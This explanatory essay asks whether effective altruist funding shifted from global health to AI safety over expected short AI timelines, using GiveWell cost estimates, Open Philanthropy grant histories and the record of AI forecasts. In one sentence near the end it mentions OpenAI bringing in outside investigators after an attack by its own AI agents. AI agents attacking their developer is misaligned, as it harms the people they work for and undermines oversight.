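# The case against moving money from global health to AI because of short AI timelines

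## Global health giving, AI timelines and the argument for moving money

Effective altruism is a movement of donors, researchers and charities who try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, and act on the answer. Many members began by donating to global health, meaning health and anti-poverty programmes in poor countries, such as malaria nets, vaccination and vitamin A. The movement also funds AI safety, which is work meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing great harm. In recent years some donors, organisations and workers have turned from global health to AI because they expect very powerful AI within years. Critics say this is a mistake where it comes at the expense of health programmes with a proven record.

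Reallocation means moving money, staff or attention from global health to AI because powerful AI seems close. Displacement is the further claim that global health received less than it would have without the turn to AI. Evidence of reallocation is not by itself evidence of displacement, because a donor can reallocate a budget in a year when total health giving rises.

### From a trial to a cost per life

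Most comparisons between health and AI start from a figure from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations to health programmes with strong evidence. Malaria nets show how GiveWell arrives at it. The nets hang over beds, and their insecticide repels or kills the mosquitoes that carry the disease. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) buys the nets, and national malaria programmes hand them out in mass campaigns, about every three years in most countries.

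Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler (2018), in *Insecticide‐treated nets for preventing malaria*, reviewed 23 randomised trials, most of which lasted between six months and two years, according to GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2021). The pooled results show 45% fewer malaria cases among people given nets. GiveWell adjusts this figure for several factors, including mosquitoes' growing resistance to the insecticide, and for Uganda it estimates a 51% cut in a child's risk of dying from malaria for each year under a net.

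GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) sets out the rest of the chain for a $1 million grant in Uganda. A net costs $4.25 to buy and deliver. People use 63% of the nets, each net in use covers 1.8 people, and 17% of those people are under five, so covering one more child under five costs about $22. The grant covers about 45,000 of these children for about two years each, or roughly 90,000 child-years. Without nets, 0.64% of them would die each year from malaria or from illnesses that malaria makes deadlier, which is about 575 deaths over the two years. If nets prevent 51% of those deaths, the grant averts a little over 290, at about $3,400 each.

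To compare nets with programmes that do other kinds of good, GiveWell measures benefits in units, where one unit is the value of doubling one very poor person's consumption for a year. Averting the death of a child under five counts as 116 units. GiveWell's benchmark is giving cash to people in poverty, which produces about 0.003 units per dollar. The Ugandan nets produce about ten times as much per dollar, counting only the young children's lives they save.

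Those lives make up 59% of the modelled benefit. Deaths averted among older children and adults add 9%, and the other 32% comes from higher income in later life for people who avoided malaria as children. GiveWell then adds 38% for further benefits and downsides outside the main model. It takes off 4% for doubts specific to the charity and 32% because other funders might have paid for some of the nets anyway. The result is 15.5 times the benchmark, and about $5,000 per death averted.

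The trials supply one link in this chain. The others come from household surveys, mortality models and staff judgement, and some are weak. The income benefit, for example, comes from two studies of old malaria eradication campaigns, and GiveWell cuts their result by 70% and is still nervous about how much it counts. Sleeping under a net saves children's lives, though, and the Ugandan figure looks conservative compared with the trial results. It implies about 3.3 deaths averted a year for every 1,000 children protected, while *Essential interventions for child health* gives about 5.5, from a Cochrane review of net trials. Part of the gap is probably because child mortality is lower today than when the trials took place.

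GiveWell has also begun to check its predictions against what happened. Before it made its largest grant, for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), it linked a national household survey to the dates of past net campaigns. It then compared nearby households on opposite sides of province borders, where only one side had recently received nets. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that campaigns reduced both malaria infections and the overall risk of child death, but that nets wear out fast there. More than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a campaign and about 50% did two years later, and the predicted share after three years was about 20%. An independent researcher has repeated the analysis, and GiveWell was still reviewing the results when it published.

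Even so, GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and warns donors against taking them literally. For the DRC grant, GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) gives a best guess of 16 times the benchmark, with a 25th-to-75th percentile range of 5.4 to 20.8 times.

People often divide a year's money by the lives it is estimated to save. In its 2025 reporting year, GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million and estimated that the programmes would save 86,000 lives, or just under $5,000 a life. On GiveWell's own estimates, this overstates the average cost of saving a life, because the 86,000 covers only grants whose primary aim was to reduce deaths. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) shows that the money also went to iron supplements, family planning, livelihoods and research, whose other benefits the 86,000 leaves out. For its four top charities, GiveWell (2021),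 on a page last updated in November 2025, gives averages from $3,500 a life for vitamin A to $5,500 for nets.

The average cost of saving a life is also the wrong figure for a donor deciding whether to move money, because health would lose the last dollars given, which do less good than the average dollar. GiveWell illustrates this with an invented case in which $1 million of nets goes to the worst-hit areas at $5,000 a life and the next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria at $8,000 a life. The funding bar, the minimum good per dollar that a funder requires before it makes a grant, limits how little the last dollar can do. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell lowered its bar that year from eight times the benchmark to six because it expected more money. A programme with the Ugandan mix of benefits exactly at the new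 bar would cost around $13,000 per death averted. Most of what GiveWell funds is well above the bar, but $5,000 is still a low estimate of the cost per life at stake when a single donor leaves.

### AI timelines, and why one movement funds both

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI with a particular ability will exist. Forecasters usually give odds, such as a 50% chance by a certain year, and the year depends a good deal on the ability they have in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, though definitions differ. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The definition of AGI doesn't require any such change, so AGI could exist for some years before the world looked much different. A short timeline puts the arrival of such AI within about ten years; published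 forecasts range from a few years to several decades.

Donors who want to do the most good per dollar can end up funding either malaria nets or AI safety. They will find nets if they look for the best-measured results, and may find AI if they look for the largest stakes that few people are working on, since a small change in the odds of an AI catastrophe could matter to everyone alive. Nobody can run a randomised trial of preventing an event that has not happened, so AI grants rest on argument, expert judgement and early technical results. Much of the disagreement depends on how far a donor trusts that kind of evidence, whatever they believe about AI timelines.

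Some funders give to both global health and AI. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It spreads that money across several worldviews (sets of values and standards of evidence) instead of giving everything to the most promising one. In the online discussion *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, one participant describes its health team as relying on more common-sense ways of doing good than its longtermist team. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, or the main one.) The same participant, who works for AMF, writes that AGI timelines make no difference to the daily job of improving net distributions. Spreading money across worldviews allowed a large funder of AI safety to also pay Coefficient Giving's (2026)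 $212 million share of the DRC grant. The approach gives even someone who thinks the case for AI is probably right a reason to keep funding health.

### The argument for reallocation

The case for moving money has four premises.

1. Powerful AI will probably exist soon.
2. Its arrival will remove most of the value of global health work.
3. A dollar spent on AI work does more good than a dollar spent on global health.
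4. It is permissible to let preventable deaths happen for the sake of that greater good.

Combined with the effective altruist aim of doing the most good one can, these premises imply that donors should shift money from health to AI. People who make the argument seldom state all four, and often rely on a short timeline alone, which is not enough to support the conclusion. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who has pledged to give to charity, accepts that superintelligence may come soon but concludes that the time to give heavily to global health is now. ScienceMon reasons that if superintelligence goes badly, the biologist will not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need much help by then. That is a coherent response to premise 1 from someone with no special skill in AI policy or conviction about it. Only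 a claim about what AI grants achieve would give such a donor a reason to switch.

Donors can also have reasons to leave global health that don't depend on AI timelines. The post *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* cites the charity evaluator's lower funding bar and the coming wave of AI money as reasons to look beyond GiveWell's recommendations. With more money going to the same programmes, a donor has a better chance of finding something more cost-effective elsewhere. This argument might well persuade someone to give to something other than bed nets, but a person who thinks AGI is fifty years away could accept all of it.

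### Undercutting and outweighing

Premise 2 is the undercutting claim and premise 3 is the outweighing claim. People slide between them, and they need different evidence.

Undercutting makes a health programme worth less than it seemed by weakening steps within GiveWell's chain. Suppose AI made malaria harmless one year after a net campaign. The nets would then be useful for about one year instead of two, and the cost per death averted in Uganda would roughly double, to $10,000. The income benefit would also be in doubt, since it depends on what today's small children earn as adults in an economy that nobody can predict. A catastrophe that killed the same children would also undercut the nets, by cutting short the lives they had saved.

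Someone can argue that AI safety outweighs global health while accepting that $5,000 saves a child in Uganda, that the child grows up, and that AI does nothing about malaria. Their claim is that the same $5,000 does more good if it pays for part of a year of an AI safety researcher's work.

The two claims therefore need separate replies. If a health advocate shows that nets bought today will wear out before any plausible date for transformative AI, that answers the undercutting claim, at least for nets, but an AI donor can accept this and still argue that AI grants do more good. If a critic shows that AI safety grants achieve very little, that answers the outweighing claim, but a health project whose benefits arrive in twenty years might still be a poor use of money if AI transforms the world in five.

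The conclusion follows from premises 1, 3 and 4 whether or not undercutting is true. Undercutting lowers the value of health giving in the comparison, which makes outweighing easier to believe. It does not by itself justify moving money to AI, because the failure of one programme does not make another one good. Much of the public argument is about whether AI will "solve" malaria, and most of it bears on undercutting, which the case does not need.

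### The critics

Global health advocates, who run, fund and study health programmes, mainly deny undercutting. They usually argue that poor countries lack money and delivery more than inventions. The DRC is an example. Nets are an old technology and cost about $6 each, delivered, but GiveWell estimated that without its grant about 16 of the country's 26 provinces would go without a mass campaign between 2027 and 2029. Many advocates also doubt outweighing, and want an estimate for AI giving backed by something like the Ugandan chain before they accept that it does more good than buying nets.

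Timeline sceptics deny that powerful AI is likely soon. Some think current methods will stall well short of AGI, and others think nobody has shown much skill at this kind of forecasting. If they are right, the case for urgency fails, and so does most of the undercutting claim. The outweighing claim might survive in a weaker form for donors who think it is worth preparing decades ahead.

Critics of longtermism argue that it is wrong to let people die now for the sake of an uncertain future. Some hold that we owe more to people already in danger than to people who may never exist. Others grant that future people count equally but object that estimates of the future benefits are too uncertain to justify withholding help that certainly works. Both objections are strongest against arguments that count future generations. Many people who fear dangerous AI within ten years are worried about everyone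 alive today, so they can reject longtermism and still claim that reducing the risk from AI matters more than the lives global health giving would save.

Many critics in all three camps accept some spending on AI. They don't object to an AI grant from a donor who would never have given to global health, but they do object when the grant comes out of a health budget. Whether that has happened has to be checked in funding records. A few critics propose that small donors stay with proven health programmes while large foundations take the speculative bets.

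## Whether AI spending took money from global health, 2021–2026

To show that AI took money from global health, a critic needs to estimate how much global health would have received otherwise. The best guide is a plan that Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving's name until late 2025) published in 2021 for its support of the programmes GiveWell recommends. Over the next four years, it gave those programmes far less than planned while its spending on AI safety grew. In 2026 it gave them far more than planned. The critic's case therefore depends on those four years and on why Open Philanthropy cut the funding.

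### What Open Philanthropy planned and what it gave

In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (2021), Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced $300 million for that year, up from $100 million in 2020, and a tentative $500 million for each of the next two years. He attributed the increase to GiveWell finding more good programmes and to growth in the assets Open Philanthropy expected to give away. Axios' *Philanthropy in the age of crypto* (2021) reported that the $500 million a year was expected to continue indefinitely, largely because Moskovitz's net worth had jumped. Berger had left room to change the plan if the assets, the funding bar or the other opportunities changed materially, and all three did within two years.

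Open Philanthropy divided its work into two portfolios. Global health and wellbeing included GiveWell's programmes, scientific research, farm animal welfare and housing reform. The other, later called global catastrophic risks, was mainly AI and pandemics. The funding bar in the table below applies to health and wellbeing grants and is in Open Philanthropy's own units. At 1,000x, a dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, that means saving a year of healthy life for about $100, or about $50 at 2,000x.

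| Year | Earlier plan for GiveWell | Commitment to GiveWell | Health and wellbeing bar | Technical AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | $100m | – | – |
| 2021 | – | $300m | about 20% lower for GiveWell | – |
| 2022 | $500m | $350m | 1,100–1,200x | – |
| 2023 | $500m | $100m | just over 2,000x | – |
| 2024 | – | $100m ($87m granted) | just over 2,000x | $46m |
| 2025 | – | $100m | just over 2,000x | $157m |
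| 2026 | $175m | $1bn ($373m granted by 30 November) | about 2,000x, then 1,000x from July | – |
| 2027–28 | – | $1.5bn for 2027, plus $2bn for malaria over both years | – | – |

The AI column covers only technical safety research. It excludes AI policy and the training of new researchers, so the full AI budget was larger. A dash means the announcement gives no comparable figure.

Between 2022 and 2025 GiveWell received commitments of $650 million, whereas a steady $500 million a year would have brought $2 billion. Its share of Open Philanthropy's grants also shrank. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* put total grants for 2022 at over $650 million, so GiveWell's $350 million was about half. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025, so GiveWell's $100 million was at most a tenth. Technical AI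 safety overtook GiveWell's programmes that year.

That is good evidence that Open Philanthropy changed its priorities. Whether AI caused health's loss depends on what else was happening.

### Why the allocation fell

Falling share prices explain the first cut. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) reported that available assets had dropped by about 40% since the end of 2021. A funder with less to give over its lifetime raises its bar for grants, and a higher bar reduces GiveWell's funding more than that of most grantees.

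Berger and Favaloro explained this with invented numbers. A charity that hands out nets might achieve 1,100x with its first $10 million and 1,000x with its next, because it only has to move on to an area with slightly less malaria. A charity that researches malaria treatments might achieve 2,000x with its first $10 million but only 500x with its next, because it runs out of good specialists to hire. If the bar rises from 950x to 1,050x, the net charity loses half its money and the research charity loses nothing.

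On that reasoning, a 40% fall in assets should have cut the planned $500 million to below $300 million. Open Philanthropy settled on $350 million because GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million of programmes above its bar, up from a forecast of $430 million. AI was not part of the explanation. The catastrophic-risk portfolio was under pressure too. Open Philanthropy had paused new commitments there and lifted the pause only in early 2023 (Berger, 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*).

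The second cut is harder to explain. Berger and Oehlsen (2023), in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, announced $300 million over three years and attributed the reduction to a much higher bar for funding, which had risen for three reasons. Assets were about a third lower than at the end of 2021. Health and wellbeing would get less than Open Philanthropy had expected, partly because it saw more opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks. And new programmes within the health and wellbeing portfolio, such as South Asian air quality and research on neglected diseases, seemed a better use of money than the last dollar given to GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell (2023) gave its donors a similar explanation, citing decreased assets and "a shift in strategy toward opportunities in other areas".

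Most of the second cut, in October 2023, must have come from choices about where to spend rather than from the fall in assets. In July 2022, with assets down 40%, Open Philanthropy committed $350 million for the year. In October 2023, with assets down by only a third, it committed $100 million a year. Assets had fallen further between those dates, which may have left everyone more cautious.

A good part of the money cut from GiveWell's allocation went to other work in the same portfolio. Berger and Oehlsen expected health and wellbeing spending to stay at roughly its 2021 level, while GiveWell's allocation dropped from $300 million to $100 million. The comparison is loose because GiveWell carried some of its 2021 money into 2022. Still, if the total held steady and GiveWell's part shrank, other health and wellbeing programmes received the difference. That shift has nothing to do with AI,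 though someone who wants more bed nets may dislike it just as much as a shift to AI.

Berger and Oehlsen also expected the portfolio to grow more slowly than they had once thought, a change connected to spending on catastrophic risks. At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy began to review how it divided money between the two portfolios. Berger (2024) reported that the review found the arguments, on balance, favoured putting additional money into catastrophic risks, provided staff could find good enough grants.

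One reason was again that a higher bar rules out more health grants than catastrophic-risk grants. Another was the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had financed a large fund for work on AI and pandemics. Open Philanthropy had expected that fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually. Without it, expected future funding for this work fell by more than half, so each remaining dollar could do more.

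So GiveWell did lose some money to AI in 2023, as part of a broader shift towards catastrophic risks. It is much less clear that short timelines were the reason. Berger wrote in 2024 that AI seemed poised to have a vast effect on society "over the next few decades", which is not a short timeline. In his March 2026 letter, he wrote that he had spent several years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and that the leadership had begun to focus more sharply on short timelines in recent months. A donor who thought transformative AI was thirty years away could have accepted the whole 2023 review.

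AI spending also grew slowly at first. Berger (2024) noted that grants against catastrophic risks had not increased much in 2023, when the expansion was mostly in staff. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put technical AI safety commitments for 2024 at roughly $50 million (later given as $46 million) and said the pace was too slow. He blamed difficulty hiring senior people and disappointment with the returns on earlier grants, neither of which is a shortage of money. In those two years, some of the money that global health did not get probably stayed invested. It could still go to health later, since the founders of Good Ventures intend to spend nearly all their wealth in their lifetimes.

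By 2025 the hiring problem had eased, and technical AI safety grants more than tripled that year while GiveWell's allocation stayed flat. This makes 2025 the year in which AI spending is most likely to have displaced health spending.

### The 2025 grant data

Someone outside the funders tried to check this in *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post combined the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and two smaller funders with summary figures from an evaluator of animal charities. It removed duplicate grants and adjusted for inflation. The databases were incomplete for 2025, so it estimated the full year from the part that looked complete. For example, GiveWell's records seemed complete to the end of June, so it doubled the first-half total.

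By these numbers, effective altruist giving had fallen steadily since 2022, and GiveWell's grants had dropped sharply in 2025. The author took this to mean that health funding was being cut to pay for AI and other longtermist work, and thought the shift was "really taking effect this year", but suspected that the GiveWell figure was wrong.

A commenter noted that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million in 2025, about $155 million more than the estimate. Another reported that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The author put in better figures, added two more funders, and posted a note withdrawing some of the original observations. In the new version, total giving no longer declined, and GiveWell's giving held steady while the rest grew.

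The corrections removed the drop in health funding on which the first reading relied, but they also raised the figures for catastrophic risks, so health's share of a growing total was still shrinking. The earlier years don't show a squeeze either. One commenter calculated that between 2022 and 2024 health grants fell by 9%, longtermist grants by 13% and animal grants by 23%. If AI was taking money from health in those years, the longtermist category should have grown. According to the same thread, Open Philanthropy's AI grants had risen over about five years while its other longtermist grants had stayed level, which hints that AI was gaining within that category.

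Better record-keeping would fix some of the problems. Funders publish grants months late, and some never publish them, so the latest year always looks low. The post covers funders that identify with effective altruism, but another commenter suspected that most of the money reaching the same charities comes from other funders. Grant totals also leave out shifts in staff and attention, such as the decision by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, to concentrate on AI.

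No database can show whether the money spent on AI would otherwise have gone to global health, because the totals would look the same either way. Discussing the growth in AI grants, the author described the money as either additional or at the expense of causes outside longtermism, without saying which. The reasons funders gave at the time are better evidence, though funders have an interest in making their choices sound sensible.

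### The 2026 commitments

Funding began a modest recovery when Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) raised the yearly amount by three-quarters, to a little over 10% of the giving planned for 2026. Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly half since the end of 2023. GiveWell had also raised only $307 million from other donors in 2024, compared with a forecast of $421 million, which left better programmes without enough money.

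Coefficient Giving said the more important reason was a change in its own calculations. In 2022 it and GiveWell scored samples of each other's grants, and Coefficient Giving concluded that its method made a grant look about 18% better than GiveWell's did. When they repeated the exercise in 2025, they still agreed on GiveWell's grants, but GiveWell now rated Coefficient Giving's grants about a third as high as Coefficient Giving did. Coefficient Giving therefore raised its correction from 1.18 to 1.6. Together with a higher estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health, this made GiveWell's programmes look 44% better than before.

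The revision matters for the 2023 cut because a 44% correction more than closes the gap that Berger and Oehlsen had suspected between their bar and GiveWell's. They had thought their bar might be up to about 30% higher, and had warned that if the gap proved real, the three-year commitment could be their last large one. If the later comparison is right, Open Philanthropy undervalued GiveWell's programmes for about two years. That mistake would have favoured its own research and policy grants in health and wellbeing rather than its AI grants, which the bar does not cover.

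Seven months later the sum rose to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), published on 23 July, gave as the main reason that the organisation now expected much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and other donors. If more donors are coming, the cheapest opportunities to save lives will be funded first, so it makes sense to spend before the cost rises. Charities also need time to hire and expand into new regions before they can use very large sums. Rapid AI progress was a secondary reason, because transformative AI that goes well might leave less need for health giving later. Good Ventures had also long wanted to spend faster.

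Coefficient Giving halved its health and wellbeing bar to about 1,000x, roughly its 2022 level. By its own conversion, that is about 4.5 times GiveWell's cash benchmark, below GiveWell's new bar of six times. GiveWell's bar was ten times the benchmark in October 2023, so a programme at seven times would qualify now but would not have then. The extra dollars buy less than the old ones did, as one would expect when the budget grows more than fivefold in a year.

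The July announcement called the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state" and warned that the future money behind it might never appear. On 30 November, Otis Reid, who leads Coefficient Giving's health and wellbeing work, announced an extension in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026). It adds $1.5 billion in 2027 for GiveWell's ordinary grants and $2 billion across 2027 and 2028 for malaria, bringing the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion. GiveWell will put part of the malaria money through a partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes. The partnership will focus on fewer countries with heavy malaria burdens and pay only for programmes that clear GiveWell's bar.

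These are commitments, and spending lags behind them. By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 GiveWell grants in 2026, worth about $373 million of the year's $1 billion. Reid's largest example is $62.6 million for more than 16 million nets in four Nigerian states. There is no 2028 figure yet for the ordinary grants.

Open Philanthropy reduced its last big promise, a plan for $500 million a year, less than eight months after making it. Berger wrote in 2022 that he felt some responsibility for GiveWell's funding gap, because he thought news of the plan had led some donors to hold off. Donors who now decide that GiveWell has enough could leave it short of money again if the surge ends.

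### Cuts in government aid

Global health lost much more to government aid cuts over the same years. When it launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries cope, Coefficient Giving (2026) reported that total aid fell by more than 20% in 2025. It also cited a projection that by 2030 health aid will be more than 25% below its 2024 level.

Coefficient Giving's commitments to GiveWell for 2026 to 2028 average $1.5 billion a year. That would not make up for a 25% fall in health aid, which ran to tens of billions of dollars a year before the cuts. The $157 million that went to technical AI safety in 2025 would have covered at most a few per cent of the shortfall. Governments made these cuts, and AI philanthropy had very little to do with the state of global health budgets in 2026.

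The aid cuts do make each private dollar more valuable, though. In Somalia, Coefficient Giving paid $3 million for health facilities and mobile clinics that had closed or reduced their services because of the cuts. GiveWell estimates that the grant will avert more than 550 deaths, at about $5,500 each. A few years earlier, a government might have paid for this care. The timing counts against Coefficient Giving, because in 2025, as aid fell faster than at any point on record, its commitment to GiveWell stayed at a fifth of the level it had planned in 2021 for 2022 and 2023.

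### What critics can still claim

If the 2026 to 2028 commitments hold, GiveWell will have received $5.15 billion from 2022 to 2028, compared with the $3.5 billion implied by the old plan of $500 million a year. A critic can answer that a grant in 2027 does not help the children who needed nets in 2024. GiveWell warned in 2023 that some programmes that could save a life for about $7,500 would go unfunded. At that price, each $100 million it lacked meant about 13,000 deaths it could have prevented, if it could have found enough such programmes.

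By the funder's own measures, the delay also seems to have reduced the good the money could do for health. Judging by the rise in Good Ventures' assets, a dollar that Open Philanthropy held back and invested at the end of 2023 had grown to about $1.50 two years later. By July 2026 the bar was half as high, so that $1.50 would do about three-quarters of the good that one dollar would have done in 2023. This estimate is crude, and the assets may have grown further since. Nobody in 2023 could have known how much the assets would grow or how far the bar would fall.

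Critics can also point out that AI budgets grew alongside health budgets. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was "urgently scaling" its work on AI and biosecurity. In his March letter, Berger acknowledged that the organisation still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Reid expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good programmes than it can pay for, even with the new commitments. If Good Ventures gave nothing to AI, some of the money it now spends there would probably go to nets.

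Money spent on AI could have gone to global health, but so could grants for farm animals, housing reform and anything else a donor funds. This complaint is weaker than the one about 2023, which was serious because GiveWell received much less than a published plan had called for. Since July 2026, critics have had to argue that an increase should have been even larger, with no published plan to measure it against.

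### Health money that depends on AI

A newer worry is that global health funding now depends on the AI boom. Coefficient Giving's July post attributed its new expectations to "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets", and there is little doubt that these are AI investments. Berger's March letter predicted a surge of philanthropy from the AI boom, and in an interview reported in Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, he estimated that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His estimate depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market.

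Only part of that would reach global health. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the future money as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy that supports health and wellbeing. If each turned out to be half of what Coefficient Giving expects, health would get an eighth of the expected amount. It thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero, and prefers to act now and correct course later.

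This weakens the view that AI and health compete for a fixed sum, since a rise in AI share prices can enlarge both budgets. It doesn't answer the displacement claim, because the new health money comes from the value of AI companies and would exist whether or not anyone funded AI safety. Stan also sees a danger for AI safety, arguing that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. For example, Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate an attack by its own AI agents.

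If shares in AI companies fell sharply, what happened in 2022 suggests that GiveWell's programmes would lose money first. Coefficient Giving said in July that its support for GiveWell responds more to changes in the bar than its other grants do, and that it could become a "far less substantial" funder. If shares fell because AI progress had stalled, global health would lose its new money just as the people who doubted short timelines turned out to be right, which is when they would most want donors to support it.

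Coefficient Giving has since linked the two fields more directly. It sometimes invests in companies that do AI safety work. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that the foundation will receive any shares from these investments, so that Coefficient Giving's AI policy work stays free of a financial interest. The foundation does not expect cash from the gift for some time and is still asking donors for money to buy nets now.

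## How good forecasts of AI's arrival have been

The case for moving money assumes that powerful AI will probably exist soon. That forecast can't be checked yet, but people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed without it. Until such AI exists, a forecast of its date can only be proven wrong by being too early, so a list of failed forecasts will always make people who expect AI soon look worse than people who expect it later. Forecasts of AI's test scores and revenue can turn out too high or too low, and in recent years they have more often been too low.

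### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, thought a small group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The work took decades. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism would fade, but he also claimed that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of human language, which chatbots now handle routinely.

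*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) assessed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. The dates were often fifty years apart. About a third fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years can claim that their work will matter soon, and will probably have changed jobs before anyone can check the prediction. The paper also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it.

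They gave two reasons to expect poor forecasts. The first is that experts judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback on the arrival of a machine that has never existed. The second is that some problems can be solved by steady effort and others need a new idea. A project manager can estimate how long steady effort will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who predicts AI's arrival by extrapolating past growth in computing power assumes that no new idea is needed.

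The paper's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so the same people appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by the forecasters' fields, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers' predictions. The samples were small, but people who choose to work on AGI seem to expect it sooner, so a donor who hears mostly from them will hear early dates.

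A poll from 1972 gives similar evidence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the respondents as 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on Sotala's behalf, gives the forecasts for human-level AI: one expert said 10 years, 16 said 20 years, 20 said 50 years and 26 said more than 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that almost three-quarters of these predictions had not yet failed. The 50-year dates have since passed, so 37 of the 63 have now failed unless today's systems count as human-level. Still, most of these researchers were far more cautious than those who gave early AI its reputation for optimism.

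### The technical case against short timelines

Sceptics in and around effective altruism object to the methods behind short timelines. One popular argument for rapid change is that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. The 25-fold figure comes from multiplying the yearly growth in computing power by the yearly growth in the efficiency of AI software. Sceptics reply that this comparison includes improvements in the machines' equipment but not in the humans', even though human researchers also get better computers each year. They add that the growth rates depend on one another, because investors will buy fewer chips if the software stops improving. Defenders answer that these trends have held while computing power grew many millions of times over, so it would be odd to assume they will stop now.

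A related dispute is whether AI can speed up its own development. Some forecasters expect AI to repeatedly write better versions of itself, and cite evidence that doubling research effort has more than doubled the efficiency of some kinds of software. Sceptics point out that this evidence comes from four narrow areas, including image recognition and programs that solve logic puzzles, and that some of it covers only a few years, so AI research as a whole might behave differently.

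Sceptics also argue that extra computing power improves AI less than it used to. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, estimated the computing power needed to get one more GPT-sized jump in ability purely by scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. His estimate was a million times the total used to train Grok 4, a leading model of that year. That is strong evidence against one route to AGI, but companies have others, and overall progress doesn't seem to have slowed. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts recent growth at about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many tests. The leading model scored 161.

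In a 2025 survey, 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Someone can call an outcome unlikely and still give it a 20% chance, so these answers are compatible with considerable worry. People who expect AGI soon often agree with sceptics about what is missing. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, listed learning from new experience, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems in April 2026. He disagrees with the sceptics mainly about how long these problems will take to solve.

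The objection that has held up best is about benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. Psychologists check that high scores on human intelligence tests go with ability outside the test, but AI developers have done much less of this checking for benchmarks. Test questions can leak into a model's training text, and most benchmarks include only questions that software can mark, which excludes much of professionals' daily work.

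Sceptics who name a test that AI can't pass are making a forecast too, and lately those forecasts have often failed within a year or two. In spring 2025 they pointed to new olympiad problems on which the best model scored 25% and the others under 5%. That July a Google model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal standard. Sceptics also relied on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people find easy and AI systems found very hard. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the third version under its standard conditions, though the foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI.

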